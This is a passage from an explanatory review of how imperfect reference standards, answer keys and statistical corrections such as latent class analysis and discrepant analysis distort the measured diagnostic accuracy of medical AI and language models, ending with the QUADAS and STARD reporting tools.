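A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the images without seeing the old labels. The scale runs from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe), and grade 1 is indeterminate. The repository's labels were grade 0 for 25 images and grade 2 or above for the other 25. The panel put 23 of the 50 at grade 1 and moved another five from grade 0 to grade 2 or above. On the 27 images with a definite grade, the students' accuracy was 78.4% alone and 80.8% with the program, a difference that was not statistically significant.

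Baltay and colleagues also tried other combinations of images and labels. An odds ratio above 1 means students did better with the program, and a p-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

| Labels used | Images | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| New panel, grade 1 left out | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Repository, same images | 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
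| Repository, only those the panel graded 1 | 23 | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| New panel, grade 1 counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| New panel, grade 1 counted as osteoarthritis | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the same 27 images, the old labels gave almost the same result as the new ones, so the smaller gain in the main comparison came mostly from dropping 23 images, not from correcting labels. The program had seemed most useful on those 23, whose repository labels the new panel could not confirm. After seeing the program's answers, students changed 116 of their own answers on these images to match the repository's label and 26 to contradict it.

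The new panel is not clearly a better standard. Before discussion, its three members had a kappa of only 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on whether an image showed osteoarthritis. They also gave higher grades on average than the repository, so they may just have drawn the boundaries between grades differently. Images with identical individual grades sometimes received different final grades.

The program may still have been useful. The 95% interval for the 27 images runs from 0.93 to 1.45, which includes the original estimate of 1.23. A more sensitive test, which compared each student's answers before and after seeing the program's, found a small gain even under the new labels (61 answers changed from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, p = 0.046). Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the result was unstable between two expert standards. The results for personality also changed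 with the labels. Extraverts appeared significantly less accurate under the repository's labels and slightly, but not significantly, more accurate under the panel's.

### Fairer contests between software and experts

An expert who helps set the answers has an unfair advantage. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question at random and their majority becomes the standard. Each of them will agree with it 75% of the time, because only one of the other two has to give the same answer. A program that guesses at random will agree with it only 50% of the time.

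*Leave-one-out scoring* removes this advantage. Researchers set one expert aside, build the standard from the others, and score both the expert and the program against it. They repeat this for each expert. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, did this for 78 cases that three dermatologists had each reviewed. They allowed the model as many diagnoses as the dermatologist had listed. The table gives the results for models given only the photographs.

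| What counts as a match | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First diagnosis on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First diagnosis is the colleagues' joint first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

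Gemini 3 Flash matched the dermatologists under the two strictest rules and trailed them under the loosest. The six-point gap in the first row is about five of the 78 cases and could be chance. The public data don't show which dermatologist gave which diagnosis, and Dolphin and Knowles could reconstruct this mostly for cases where the dermatologists had listed many diagnoses, so the cases they used were unusually uncertain. They tested low- and mid-priced models and describe the results as a lower bound on what AI could do.

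Another fair design uses one group of experts to set the answers and a different group to compete with the software. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019) had three dermatologists set the answer for each of 963 cases and six others compete with a program. The program's first diagnosis matched the panel's in 67% of cases, and the competing dermatologists' first diagnoses matched the panel's in 63%.

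This design still gives the program the benefit of averaging, because it had learned from panels whose opinions Liu and colleagues combined by the same rule, whereas each dermatologist gave a single opinion. The program also did worse than the dermatologists on skin cancer, despite its overall lead. In the 83 cases that the panel called skin cancer, its first diagnosis was right 57% of the time, compared with 71% for the dermatologists. When up to three diagnoses counted, the program's lead over all cases grew to 90% against 75%, but dermatologists often listed fewer than three, so they had fewer chances to be right.

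The result also depends on which doctors the software is compared with. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study of 652 physicians in which an AI model beat the less experienced ones but not the experts. A developer who tested the model against only the less experienced physicians could truthfully report that it had outperformed doctors.

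None of these designs can show that software is better than the experts who set the answers. For that, researchers need evidence independent of both, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness. On a yes-or-no question, they need this evidence only for the cases where the software and the experts disagree, because in all the others both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a program and a panel disagree on 60 of 1,000 X-rays, and three years of follow-up prove the program right on 40 and the panel right on 20. The program is two percentage points more accurate, no matter how many of the other 940 both got wrong.

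Checking only the cases where the software and the experts disagree, as with the prostate slides from Erbil, would not show how accurate either is. The evidence must also not depend on whose opinion doctors acted on, as the short follow-up in the Swedish mammography data did.

### Answer keys for language models

Language models can also diagnose from a written description of a patient. The answer counted as correct may be the final diagnosis in a published case report, an examiner's intended answer or the opinion of a panel. A model can be marked right where doctors were wrong if a biopsy or genetic test settled the diagnosis. But if the model is scored against doctors' opinions, it can't be shown to outperform those doctors, just as an X-ray program can't be shown to outperform the panel it is scored against.

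A written case can be too easy even if its answer key is correct. The writer usually knows the diagnosis when choosing which details to include, whereas a doctor meeting the patient has to discover which details matter. If the case was published before the model was trained, the model may also reproduce the answer from its training data.

*Mind the Rarities* (2026), which tests models on 6,354 skin cases covering 2,101 conditions, uses another language model to decide whether each diagnosis matches the answer key. Comparing the words alone would not work, because "atopic dermatitis" and "eczema" can mean the same disease, while "psoriasis" and "eczema" are different diseases that may still receive a high text-similarity score.

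A lenient grader can make a model appear more accurate than doctors who are equally accurate. Suppose a model and a group of doctors are each right in 60% of cases. The doctors choose from a fixed list, so they score 60%. The model writes its own answers, and the grader accepts 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The model then scores 69% (57% plus 12%). If the grader accepted only 10% of the wrong answers, the model would score 61%.

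Strict matching can instead lower scores because of how answers are worded. Dolphin and Knowles converted the models' answers to a list of 370 conditions and counted any that didn't fit as wrong. All of the answers from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o-mini fitted, but only 89.4% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Claude tended to use more specific terms, so some of its low score may reflect wording. In Liu and colleagues' study, clinicians were also marked wrong for writing "contact dermatitis" when the key said "allergic contact dermatitis".

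The measured gap between software and experts can depend on how many guesses are allowed. In *Publicly Available Large Language Models for Trichoscopy*, which used magnified images of hair and scalp, AI models were right in 18.2% of cases on their main diagnosis and in 44.4% when their alternatives also counted. Dermatologists were right in 58.1% and 68.3%, respectively. Counting alternatives therefore reduced the dermatologists' lead from about 40 percentage points to about 24.

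A fairer test would have doctors and models answer in the same format with the same number of guesses. Clinicians could then grade a mixed sample of the answers without knowing which came from a model. Their grades would also show how often an automatic grader misjudges whether an answer matches the reference diagnosis.

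## Can statistics recover the true accuracy when no standard is perfect?

Researchers often lack independent evidence such as a biopsy, and may have only a set of tests that all make errors. Statisticians have developed ways to estimate a program's true accuracy from such data. The Begg and Greenes method corrects for missing reference results, whereas these methods deal with wrong ones. Each requires an assumption that researchers can't fully check with the data.

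### Working backwards from known error rates

If researchers know how often the reference standard errs, and the program errs independently of it, they can calculate the program's true accuracy from its apparent accuracy. Staquet and colleagues published this correction in 1981. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the standard was 80% sensitive and 98% specific. The program flagged 769 of the 980 people the standard classified as positive and 631 of the 9,020 it classified as negative.

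The first step is to find D, the number of people with the disease. The standard detects 80% of them and wrongly calls 2% of the others positive:

980 = 0.80 × D + 0.02 × (10,000 − D)

D is therefore 1,000. The standard's positives must be 800 diseased and 180 healthy people, and its negatives 200 diseased and 8,820 healthy people. The program's sensitivity (Se) and false-alarm rate (F) then have to satisfy two equations:

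769 = 800 × Se + 180 × F

631 = 200 × Se + 8,820 × F

The only solution is a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which are the true values.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed error rates. Assuming that the standard is 99% specific gives a sensitivity of 86%, but assuming that it is 97% specific gives 107%, which is impossible.

Impossible values also turn up in real data. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* applied the correction to two fluorescence devices that detect decay in children's teeth, with visual inspection as the standard. For deep decay, the corrected sensitivities were 104% and 109%. For early decay, the estimated prevalence was 120%. The inspectors had marked 92% of the teeth as decayed, but the error rates taken from earlier studies implied that inspection detects only 80% of decayed teeth. With those error rates,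 no mixture of sound and decayed teeth could have produced the 92%. Impossible values can be easy to overlook. In an example by Sherwin, the formula gives a specificity of 101.5%, which the paper prints as 1.00.

An impossible value doesn't show which assumption is wrong. In simulations, such values also arose by chance when the error rates were right and the prevalence was below 10% or above 90%.

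The correction can give wrong results when the program and the standard err on the same cases, even if the error rates it uses are exactly right. In the example, the corrected sensitivity exceeds 100% once the overlap between the program's errors and the standard's is about a fifth of the way from the chance level to the maximum. The Seoul lung-cancer study allows a test on real data, because pathology showed how accurate its panel was. Correcting for the panel's known error rates leaves the program's sensitivity at 94.6%, although the true figure was 82.6%, and raises its specificity to about 110%.

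### Combining several tests by a fixed rule

A *composite reference standard* combines two or more tests using the same rule for every patient. Under an "any positive" rule, one positive result is enough for a diagnosis, which makes the standard more sensitive and less specific. An "all positive" rule requires every test to be positive and has the opposite effect.

The table shows the measured accuracy of a program with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% when 10% of people have the disease. Each component test is 80% sensitive and 98% specific, and all errors are independent.

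| Standard | Standard's own sensitivity / specificity | Program's measured sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% / 98% | 78.5% / 93.0% |
| Two tests, any positive | 96% / 96% | 70.6% / 94.6% |
| Two tests, all positive | 64% / 99.96% | 94.5% / 91.5% |

Adding a second test under the "any positive" rule makes the measured sensitivity less accurate, because it nearly doubles the number of healthy people the standard misclassifies as diseased. The "all positive" rule misses over a third of cases but gives almost the right sensitivity.

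*Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with 100 patients who had a rapid test for trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection. The composite standard combined culture and microscopy. The rapid test was 89% sensitive and 98% specific when a positive result on either culture or microscopy counted as infection (the "any positive" rule), and 96% sensitive and 80% specific when both had to be positive (the "all positive" rule). The paper's counts imply 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity against culture alone.

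In Qin and colleagues' tuberculosis study, switching from "any positive" to "all positive" would have halved the number of cases.

A second test helps only if it catches the first one's mistakes, so Naaktgeboren and colleagues suggest choosing tests that examine different biological aspects of the disease. They also ask researchers to fix the rule for combining the tests in advance, and to publish the program's results for every combination of test results so that readers can work out the accuracy under a different rule.

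### Retesting only the disagreements

In *discrepant analysis*, researchers repeat the reference test, or use another one, only when the program and the first standard disagree. As with the rereading of the prostate slides from Erbil, this can only raise the program's scores.

Retesting the disagreements raises the measured accuracy even of a program that guesses. Suppose a program flags each of the 10,000 people by coin toss, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 50%. Researchers then retest the roughly 5,000 people on whom the program and the original standard disagree, using an independent test as accurate as that standard, and accept the new result. The retest moves about 168 people from diseased to healthy and another 168 from healthy to diseased, and each change turns a disagreement with the program into an agreement. The program's measured sensitivity rises to 67% and its measured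 specificity to 52%.

The adjusted score can also be close to the true accuracy. If a perfect test settles the disagreements in the original example, the program's measured accuracy rises from 78.5% and 93.0% to 96.0% and 95.1%. But if the program shares as many errors with the standard as possible, its measured accuracy after the same retesting is 100% and 97%. Researchers who retest only the disagreements cannot tell these situations apart, because the shared errors are among the cases they did not retest.

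### Latent class analysis

The correction by Staquet and colleagues requires the standard's error rates as inputs, whereas latent class analysis is used to estimate them. It treats the true disease state as a hidden (latent) yes-or-no variable, so no test has to serve as the standard. The estimates are the prevalence and error rates that best explain the observed pattern of results.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed how this works for two tests in two populations. Two tests can give four patterns of results: both positive, both negative, or one of each in either order. If the tests err independently, the share of people with two positive results is:

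Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

Here p is the prevalence, and each test has its own sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). The other patterns have similar formulas. The four shares must add up to 100%, so each population gives three independent numbers. Two populations give six, and there are six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

Three tests in one population also provide just enough data. Their results can form eight patterns, which give seven independent numbers to estimate seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and one prevalence). The last column of the table shows the case where every pair of tests can share errors, which adds two unknowns per pair, one among diseased people and one among healthy people.

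| Design | Numbers in the data | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if every pair may share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| Five tests, one population | 31 | 11 | 31 |

Having enough numbers is necessary but doesn't guarantee a single answer. For instance, a solution with the labels "diseased" and "healthy" swapped fits the data equally well, so researchers have to rule it out by assuming the tests are better than chance.

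*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions behind the two-population method. Prevalence must differ between the populations, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must err independently. The first two assumptions often conflict in medicine. A hospital has a higher prevalence of lung cancer than a screening programme, but its patients have larger tumours, which are easier to see on an X-ray.

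### Why a trained program breaks the independence assumption

If tests err independently, their results agree more often than chance only because they all detect the disease. A statistical model that assumes independent errors therefore treats strong agreement as evidence of accuracy. But a program trained on a radiologist's labels also agrees with that radiologist because it has learned the same mistakes, and the model can't distinguish this agreement from agreement due to accuracy.

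Suppose that a radiologist is 80% sensitive and 98% specific, a program copies the radiologist exactly, and a laboratory test is 95% sensitive and 95% specific. At 10% prevalence, the model estimates that the radiologist and the program are both perfect and that the laboratory test is 78.5% sensitive and 93.0% specific, the same figures it would get if the radiologist were the reference standard. The laboratory test is the best of the three but ranks last because the other two make the same errors and it doesn't share them.

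Repeating a test doesn't help researchers estimate its accuracy if it makes the same errors each time. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* gives a "Rule of Three", under which researchers can estimate a test's accuracy from three or more observations per person. Running one program three times would give three observations, but the program would probably miss the same tumour each time. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that such correlation between a language model's repeated answers biases an ordinary latent class model. They added a parameter for the correlation, which raised the coverage of their 95% intervals to 90% in one test.

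Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived the estimates under the assumption that tests err independently, and concluded that the estimates "have no basis" when that assumption fails. They advise against using the method in practice. That may be too strict when the alternative is to treat a poor test as perfect. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests, four of which shared errors. When the shared errors were among infected people and the model did not account for them, its 95% interval for the fifth test's specificity contained the true value only 8% of the time. But treating the fifth test as perfect was worse, because it understated the other tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points.

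### What it costs to allow for shared errors

Researchers can add shared errors to the model, but they then need more tests or more assumptions. If every pair of tests may share errors, even five tests give only just enough numbers to fit the model, as the table shows. Most studies therefore assume that only certain pairs share errors, or that several pairs share them to the same degree.

Estimates of accuracy can change depending on which pairs of tests are assumed to share errors. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand. Across six such assumptions, the estimated sensitivity of culture ranged from 60% to 74%, and the estimated specificity of one blood test ranged from 75% to 87%. The model that fitted best allowed four of the tests to share errors in both infected and uninfected people, and gave an estimated sensitivity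 of 67% for culture.

A model's good fit to the data is weak evidence that its assumptions are right. With three tests, there are as many unknowns as numbers to estimate them from, so a model that wrongly assumes independence can often fit perfectly. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) suggests using more than three sets of labels and comparing the estimates from different subsets, but warns that similar estimates do not prove independence, since all the subsets could contain the same shared errors.

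Models that automatically search for shared errors can also be unreliable. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) used a model that searched every pair of five tests for shared errors, in both diseased and healthy people. It produced a stable answer in 78% of simulated datasets, but in only 43% to 59% of the largest ones, which had 5,000 people each. Specifying which pairs shared errors helped but did not always remove the bias. In data resembling a study of childhood tuberculosis, with 2,000 children, a model with the correct structure still overestimated the sensitivity of culture by 7 percentage points on average.

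### Cancers that every reader missed

In the Seoul study, the latent class labels came closest to pathology, but the program's sensitivity and specificity were 97.4% and 90.0% against those labels, compared with 82.6% and 100% against pathology.

Huh and colleagues suggest that the method did well because it learned each expert's habits and so didn't depend on the biases of a few. But it can't correct a bias that all ten experts share. Some of the 50 cancers were invisible on the X-ray, and bone, the heart or another structure partly hid 23 of them. The method labelled about 14 of the 50 patients with cancer as healthy. The program had flagged about six of those 14, and all six counted as false alarms.

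More readers or a better statistical model would not recover cancers that are invisible on an X-ray. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have lung cancer and that 20 of the tumours are invisible. Three readers each find 90% of the visible tumours, independently of one another, and raise no false alarms. Each reader therefore finds 72 of the 100 cancers, a true sensitivity of 72%. The invisible tumours produce three negative readings, just as healthy lungs do, so the model estimates that there are 80 cancers and that each reader finds 90% of them. These estimates fit the data perfectly, and only information from outside the X-ray, such as a CT scan, could reveal the error.

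### Weighting readers by their reliability

The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, applies the same idea to human readers. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each reader disagrees with them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to readers who seem more reliable, and repeats the two steps until the labels stop changing. The model can handle more than two possible diagnoses, and it doesn't require every reader to have seen every image.

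One accurate reader's opinion can outweigh the opinions of two less accurate readers. Suppose that cancer and no cancer are equally likely, that one reader is right 90% of the time and says "cancer", and that two others are right 60% of the time and say "no cancer". The first opinion multiplies the odds of cancer by 9 (0.9/0.1), and each of the others divides them by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). The odds of cancer are then 4 to 1, although most of the readers said there was none.

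The calculation again assumes that the readers make errors independently. If two readers trained at the same hospital overlook the same sign, their agreement makes both seem reliable, and the model gives less weight to a third reader who noticed it.

According to Olayinka, the NuCLS collection of breast-cancer images has labels inferred from several pathologists' annotations by this kind of statistical procedure. These labels are called "P-truth", but no independent evidence has confirmed that they are correct.

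### Estimating agreement instead of accuracy

Olayinka's own study used the NuCLS images to estimate how well a program, HoVer-Net, would agree with a new pathologist, which doesn't require knowing the true answer. HoVer-Net had classified each selected location as containing a cell nucleus or not, and readers had judged the same locations. A Bayesian model, which combines data with prior assumptions about unknown quantities, estimated how much readers vary and predicted a new reader's answers.

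Agreement is easier to estimate than accuracy, but the estimate still depended on the model. For readers who worked without software suggestions, a model of the readers alone gave an agreement of 52.8% (95% interval 52.2% to 53.5%). A second model, which assumed that some nuclei are easier for both people and software to detect, gave 57.9% (interval 56.7% to 59.1%). The intervals don't overlap, so each leaves out most of the uncertainty about which model is right. When each of the five patients was omitted in turn, the second model's estimate ranged from 50% to 65%.

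The readers agreed with the program at 87% of the locations where it had found a nucleus, but at only 19% of those where it had not. Either the program missed many nuclei or the readers marked things that were not nuclei, and no one can determine which from a model of agreement. A laboratory can still use agreement with a future pathologist to estimate how often its staff will dispute the program's output.

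### Trying a range of error rates

When no single set of assumptions is convincing, researchers can calculate the program's accuracy under every plausible set and report the range. This is called a *sensitivity analysis*, and "sensitivity" here means how much the result depends on the assumptions. Chavoshi and colleagues did a version of this in their simulations, calculating apparent accuracy with the most and the least possible overlap between the program's errors and the labels' errors.

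The same approach also works in reverse, from measured to true accuracy. The table shows the results for the example of 10,000 people, in which the program's measured sensitivity was 78.5%. In every row, the standard's assumed sensitivity is 80%.

| Assumed specificity of the standard | True sensitivity if errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.5% | 63% | 83% |
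| 99% | 86% | 61% | 89% |
| 98% | 95% | 59% | 97% |
| 97% | Impossible (107%) | 56% | 100% |

The last row is impossible only if the errors are independent. If they may overlap, an assumed specificity of 97% is consistent with the data.

The lowest values assume that the program, like an exact copy of the standard, flagged none of the diseased people the standard missed. The true sensitivity of a program trained on the same kind of labels is therefore likely to be below the figure for independent errors, but the table can't show how far below.

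Giving a better test to a small random sample of people can narrow the range. If the standard is 98% specific, between 0 and 200 of the 631 people whom only the program flagged have the disease. This uncertainty accounts for 20 of the 38 points between the lowest and highest values. Testing 100 of the 631 would typically estimate that part to within about 5 points. The other 18 points depend on how many of the 769 people whom both the program and the standard classified as positive are healthy, so researchers need to sample this group as well.

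## How much does the choice matter across published studies, and what must authors report?

To look for the effect of the reference standard, reviewers can group published studies by the standard they used and compare average scores. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, did this for software that reads medical images. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting gastrointestinal luminal pathologies* (Parkash, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2022) covered the digestive tract. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) covered broken bones on X-rays. *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound* (Gatta, Gatta and colleagues, 2025) covered thyroid lumps.

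| Software | Reference standard | Studies | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digestive tract | Expert opinion | 20 | 90.5% (86.5–93.4) | 93.3% (88.1–96.4) |
| Digestive tract | Histology | 14 | 79.8% (38.2–96.2) | 97.6% (94.0–99.1) |
| Fractures | Expert consensus | 8 | 92% (89–94) | 89% (85–92) |
| Fractures | Anything else | 7 | 90% (76–96) | 90% (86–93) |
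| Thyroid nodules | Cytology (cells drawn out through a needle) | 6 | 91% (88–93) | 87% (76–93) |
| Thyroid nodules | Histology | 14 | 86% (83–88) | 82% (77–86) |

At face value, the choice of reference standard matters a lot in the digestive tract, somewhat in the thyroid and hardly at all for fractures, but none of these conclusions is reliable.

### What the three averages hide

The interval around the 79.8% is so wide that sensitivity against histology could be higher than sensitivity against experts. The calculation also seems to contain an error. In Parkash and colleagues' table of studies, 11 of the 14 histology studies have a sensitivity above 80%, and at most two reach the pooled specificity of 97.6%. Eleven of the 14 also belong to the review's group of studies on neoplasms (growths that are or may become cancer), which has a pooled specificity of only 82.6%.

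Even a correct calculation would have compared different tasks. Most of the histology studies tested whether a program could identify the type of growth, which researchers usually determine from a tissue sample. Only 4 of the 20 expert-opinion studies were in the neoplasm group. Many of the others tested whether a program could detect a polyp, which an expert can judge from the image. Sensitivity was higher for detecting polyps (94.0%) than for diagnosing neoplasms (86.3%), so it would differ somewhat between the two standards even if both were perfect.

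For fractures, the problem is that the group labelled "anything else" mixes better and worse standards. A CT report is probably better than an expert panel reading X-rays, but others in the group, such as one doctor's opinion or the routine X-ray report, are probably worse. Their effects could cancel out in the average.

The individual fracture studies differ much more. The two that used CT as the reference standard reported the lowest sensitivities in the review, 42% and 72%. The 72% comes from a study of the program BoneView on hands and wrists, where the pooled sensitivity of all the fracture programs was 95%. This gap is consistent with experts and software overlooking the same faint cracks on X-rays. The 42% is harder to interpret because it comes from a different product, tested on chest X-rays of injured patients. Broken ribs are hard to see on X-rays, and the programs found only 66%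 of them on average.

The two CT studies may also partly explain why Husarek and colleagues found a higher pooled sensitivity in studies with industry funding (94%) than in those without (89%). The researchers suggest that selective reporting and favourable study designs may be responsible. But neither CT study had industry funding, and by a rough calculation, leaving them out would raise the average for studies without such funding to about 92%.

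Husarek and colleagues recommend CT as the reference standard for future studies. They also suggest taking the fracture cases from patients who had surgery to fix the bone, and confirming the healthy cases by CT. Using only surgical patients would make the positive labels very reliable, but it would leave out most of the small cracks that need only a plaster cast and are the easiest to miss. A program's measured sensitivity would then be higher than its sensitivity in ordinary patients.

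For the thyroid, Gatta and colleagues tested the difference between cytology and histology with a meta-regression, which estimates how far a feature of the studies explains the differences in their results. The p-values were 0.238 for sensitivity and 0.188 for specificity. They conclude that the choice of standard did not substantially influence performance, which is more than the test can show. With only six studies in the cytology group, it could easily have missed a real difference of five points. (The published coefficient doesn't help to judge this. On the scale that the paper names, it would mean a difference of less than one point in sensitivity, which doesn't fit the averages in the table.)

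The difference could also be real without either standard being wrong. Gatta and colleagues left out nodules with an indeterminate result. This excludes nodules whose cells look ambiguous from the cytology studies, but some of them stay in the histology studies because surgeons often remove them and a pathologist then gives a definite answer. The histology studies may therefore contain harder cases. Both groups of studies probably contain too few of the harmless-looking nodules that doctors only watch.

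### Why one set of patients is better evidence than twenty studies

Researchers use CT as the reference standard where patients have CT scans anyway, and histology where surgeons operate, so studies with different standards may also have different kinds of patients. Suppose that a program finds 85% of the fractures that experts can see on X-rays, but only 70% of those that CT shows in the same patients. Suppose also that the studies using CT come from major trauma centres, where fractures are larger and the program finds 85% of those that CT shows. Both groups of studies would average 85%, and a reviewer would wrongly conclude that the standard makes no difference. With other patients, the comparison could show a difference that the standard didn't cause.

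Chance variation between studies also makes the effect of the reference standard harder to detect. Suppose sensitivity varies between studies with a standard deviation of 10 points, for reasons unrelated to the reference standard. A comparison between groups of eight and seven studies would then have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, even if each study had thousands of patients. A true effect of 10 points would go undetected about half the time.

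More studies would reduce the margin of error, but errors in opposite directions can still cancel out in the average. False positives in the reference standard lower a program's measured sensitivity, and errors that the program shares with the standard raise it. If half of the studies have mainly the first problem and half have mainly the second, the average sensitivity could be about right even though nearly every study's estimate is wrong.

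Scoring one program on the same patients against two standards avoids most of this. The threshold and images also stay the same, so any change in the score comes from patients whom the two standards classify differently. In the studies of teeth, lung cancer and health-screening X-rays that did this, sensitivity was 12 to 20 points lower against a better standard than against readings of the X-ray. The pooled comparisons for fractures and the thyroid show differences of 2 and 5 points.

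Those larger figures come from only a few studies, and researchers may be more likely to publish such a comparison when the difference is striking. The method can also be used only on patients who received both standards, and they may not be typical. In the Cambodian tuberculosis programme, for example, most people who received the laboratory test had already had a suspicious X-ray.

Methodologists apply the same principle when they compare two tests. *Quadas-c* (2021) describes a tool for judging such comparisons, in which reviewers check whether every participant received all the tests or was randomly assigned to one. Comparisons of two reference standards should be checked the same way, and none of the three meta-analyses could pass that check.

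### How reviewers rate the standard

Most reviewers of diagnostic studies use *QUADAS-2* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011), which has four domains: patient selection, index test, reference standard, and flow and timing. Reviewers rate the risk of bias in each domain as low, high or unclear. For the reference standard, they judge whether it is likely to classify patients correctly and whether the people applying it knew the program's answer. They assess partial and differential verification under flow and timing.

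*Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) collected risk-of-bias ratings from reviews of diagnostic AI published up to the end of 2020. Of 423 studies with ratings, 121 (28.6%) had a high or unclear risk of bias in the reference-standard domain. The proportion was higher for patient selection, at 57.5%. A quarter of the reviews had not assessed the quality of the studies they included.

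The figure of 121 is probably too low. Only 48 of those studies were rated high risk rather than unclear, and 32 of the 48 came from a single review of tuberculosis software. Its reviewers rated all but one of their 33 studies high risk because the reference standard was a human reading of the chest X-ray, with no sputum culture to confirm it. In the other reviews combined, only 16 of 390 studies (4%) were rated high risk, although many of the 390 also relied on people looking at images.

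Parkash and colleagues, who were among the more lenient reviewers, rated the reference standard as low risk in 54 of their 73 studies, including many in which experts had labelled the images that the program read. The two teams used the same tool but disagreed about whether an expert's reading is good enough. A low-risk rating therefore means little unless the reviewers explain which reference standards they accepted.

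Published studies often give too little information to judge how much the choice of reference standard matters. *Reference standard methodology in the clinical evaluation of AI chest X-ray algorithms* (Duncan, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 papers on software for detecting lung cancer and other cancers of the chest. The papers covered 24 products and differed in which abnormalities counted, which method confirmed them, who sat on the panels and how the panels settled disagreements. They reported a quarter of the details about the reference standard inadequately, and 37% of the studies left out some part of how they had set it. In other fields, about a fifth of studies with expert panels don't explain how the panel reached its decisions.

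### QUADAS-3 and two versions of QUADAS-AI

A new edition of the tool, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. The University of Bristol's website, which hosts the tool, now lists the four domains as participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Reviewers describe the ideal trial for their question before looking at any study. This should reduce disagreements like the one over expert readings, because reviewers have to decide at the start what would count as a correct diagnosis.

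Reviewers also now rate each accuracy estimate separately, whereas under QUADAS-2 they had to give one rating to the whole study. If a paper scores a dental program against both X-ray readings and CT, the two sensitivities can now receive different ratings.

Early results suggest that the new edition can produce strict ratings. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, a 2026 review of a tissue stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer, applied it to 28 estimates. The reviewers rated 16 as high risk in the target-condition domain and 8 as low risk. The studies' main problems included confirming the mutation in only some patients and leaving out equivocal results, both of which also occur in studies of software.

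The version for AI, QUADAS-AI, is less settled. Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues (2024) published a plan for developing it in *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*, because QUADAS-2 does not cover problems specific to AI. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability*, a review from July 2026, still lists it as in development. Yet reviewers already report using it. In January 2026, *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* described a QUADAS-AI with four domains, and *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma* described one with five. Readers who see the name in a paper should therefore check which questions the reviewers answered.

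### What authors have to report

Unlike QUADAS, which is for people who review studies, STARD is for people who write them. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015) lists STARD 2015 v1.1 as the current version and reports that more than 300 journals endorse it. Eight STARD items directly concern the reference standard. The table pairs them with problems from earlier sections.

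| STARD item | What authors state | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| 10b | How they applied the standard, in enough detail to repeat it | Whether one trainee or several specialists set the labels |
| 11 | Why they chose it, if there were alternatives | Whether a CT scan or biopsy result was available but not used |
| 12b | The cut-off for a positive result, and whether they fixed it in advance | Which amount of plaque counted as Alzheimer's disease |
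| 13b | Whether the people applying the standard knew the program's result | Incorporation bias |
| 15 | What they did with indeterminate results | Whether they dropped the hardest cases |
| 16 | What they did with missing results | Partial verification |
| 22 | The time and any treatment between the test and the standard | Whether the disease could have begun or cleared up in between |
| 23 | The full table of program results against the standard | How the score would change if the standard had errors |

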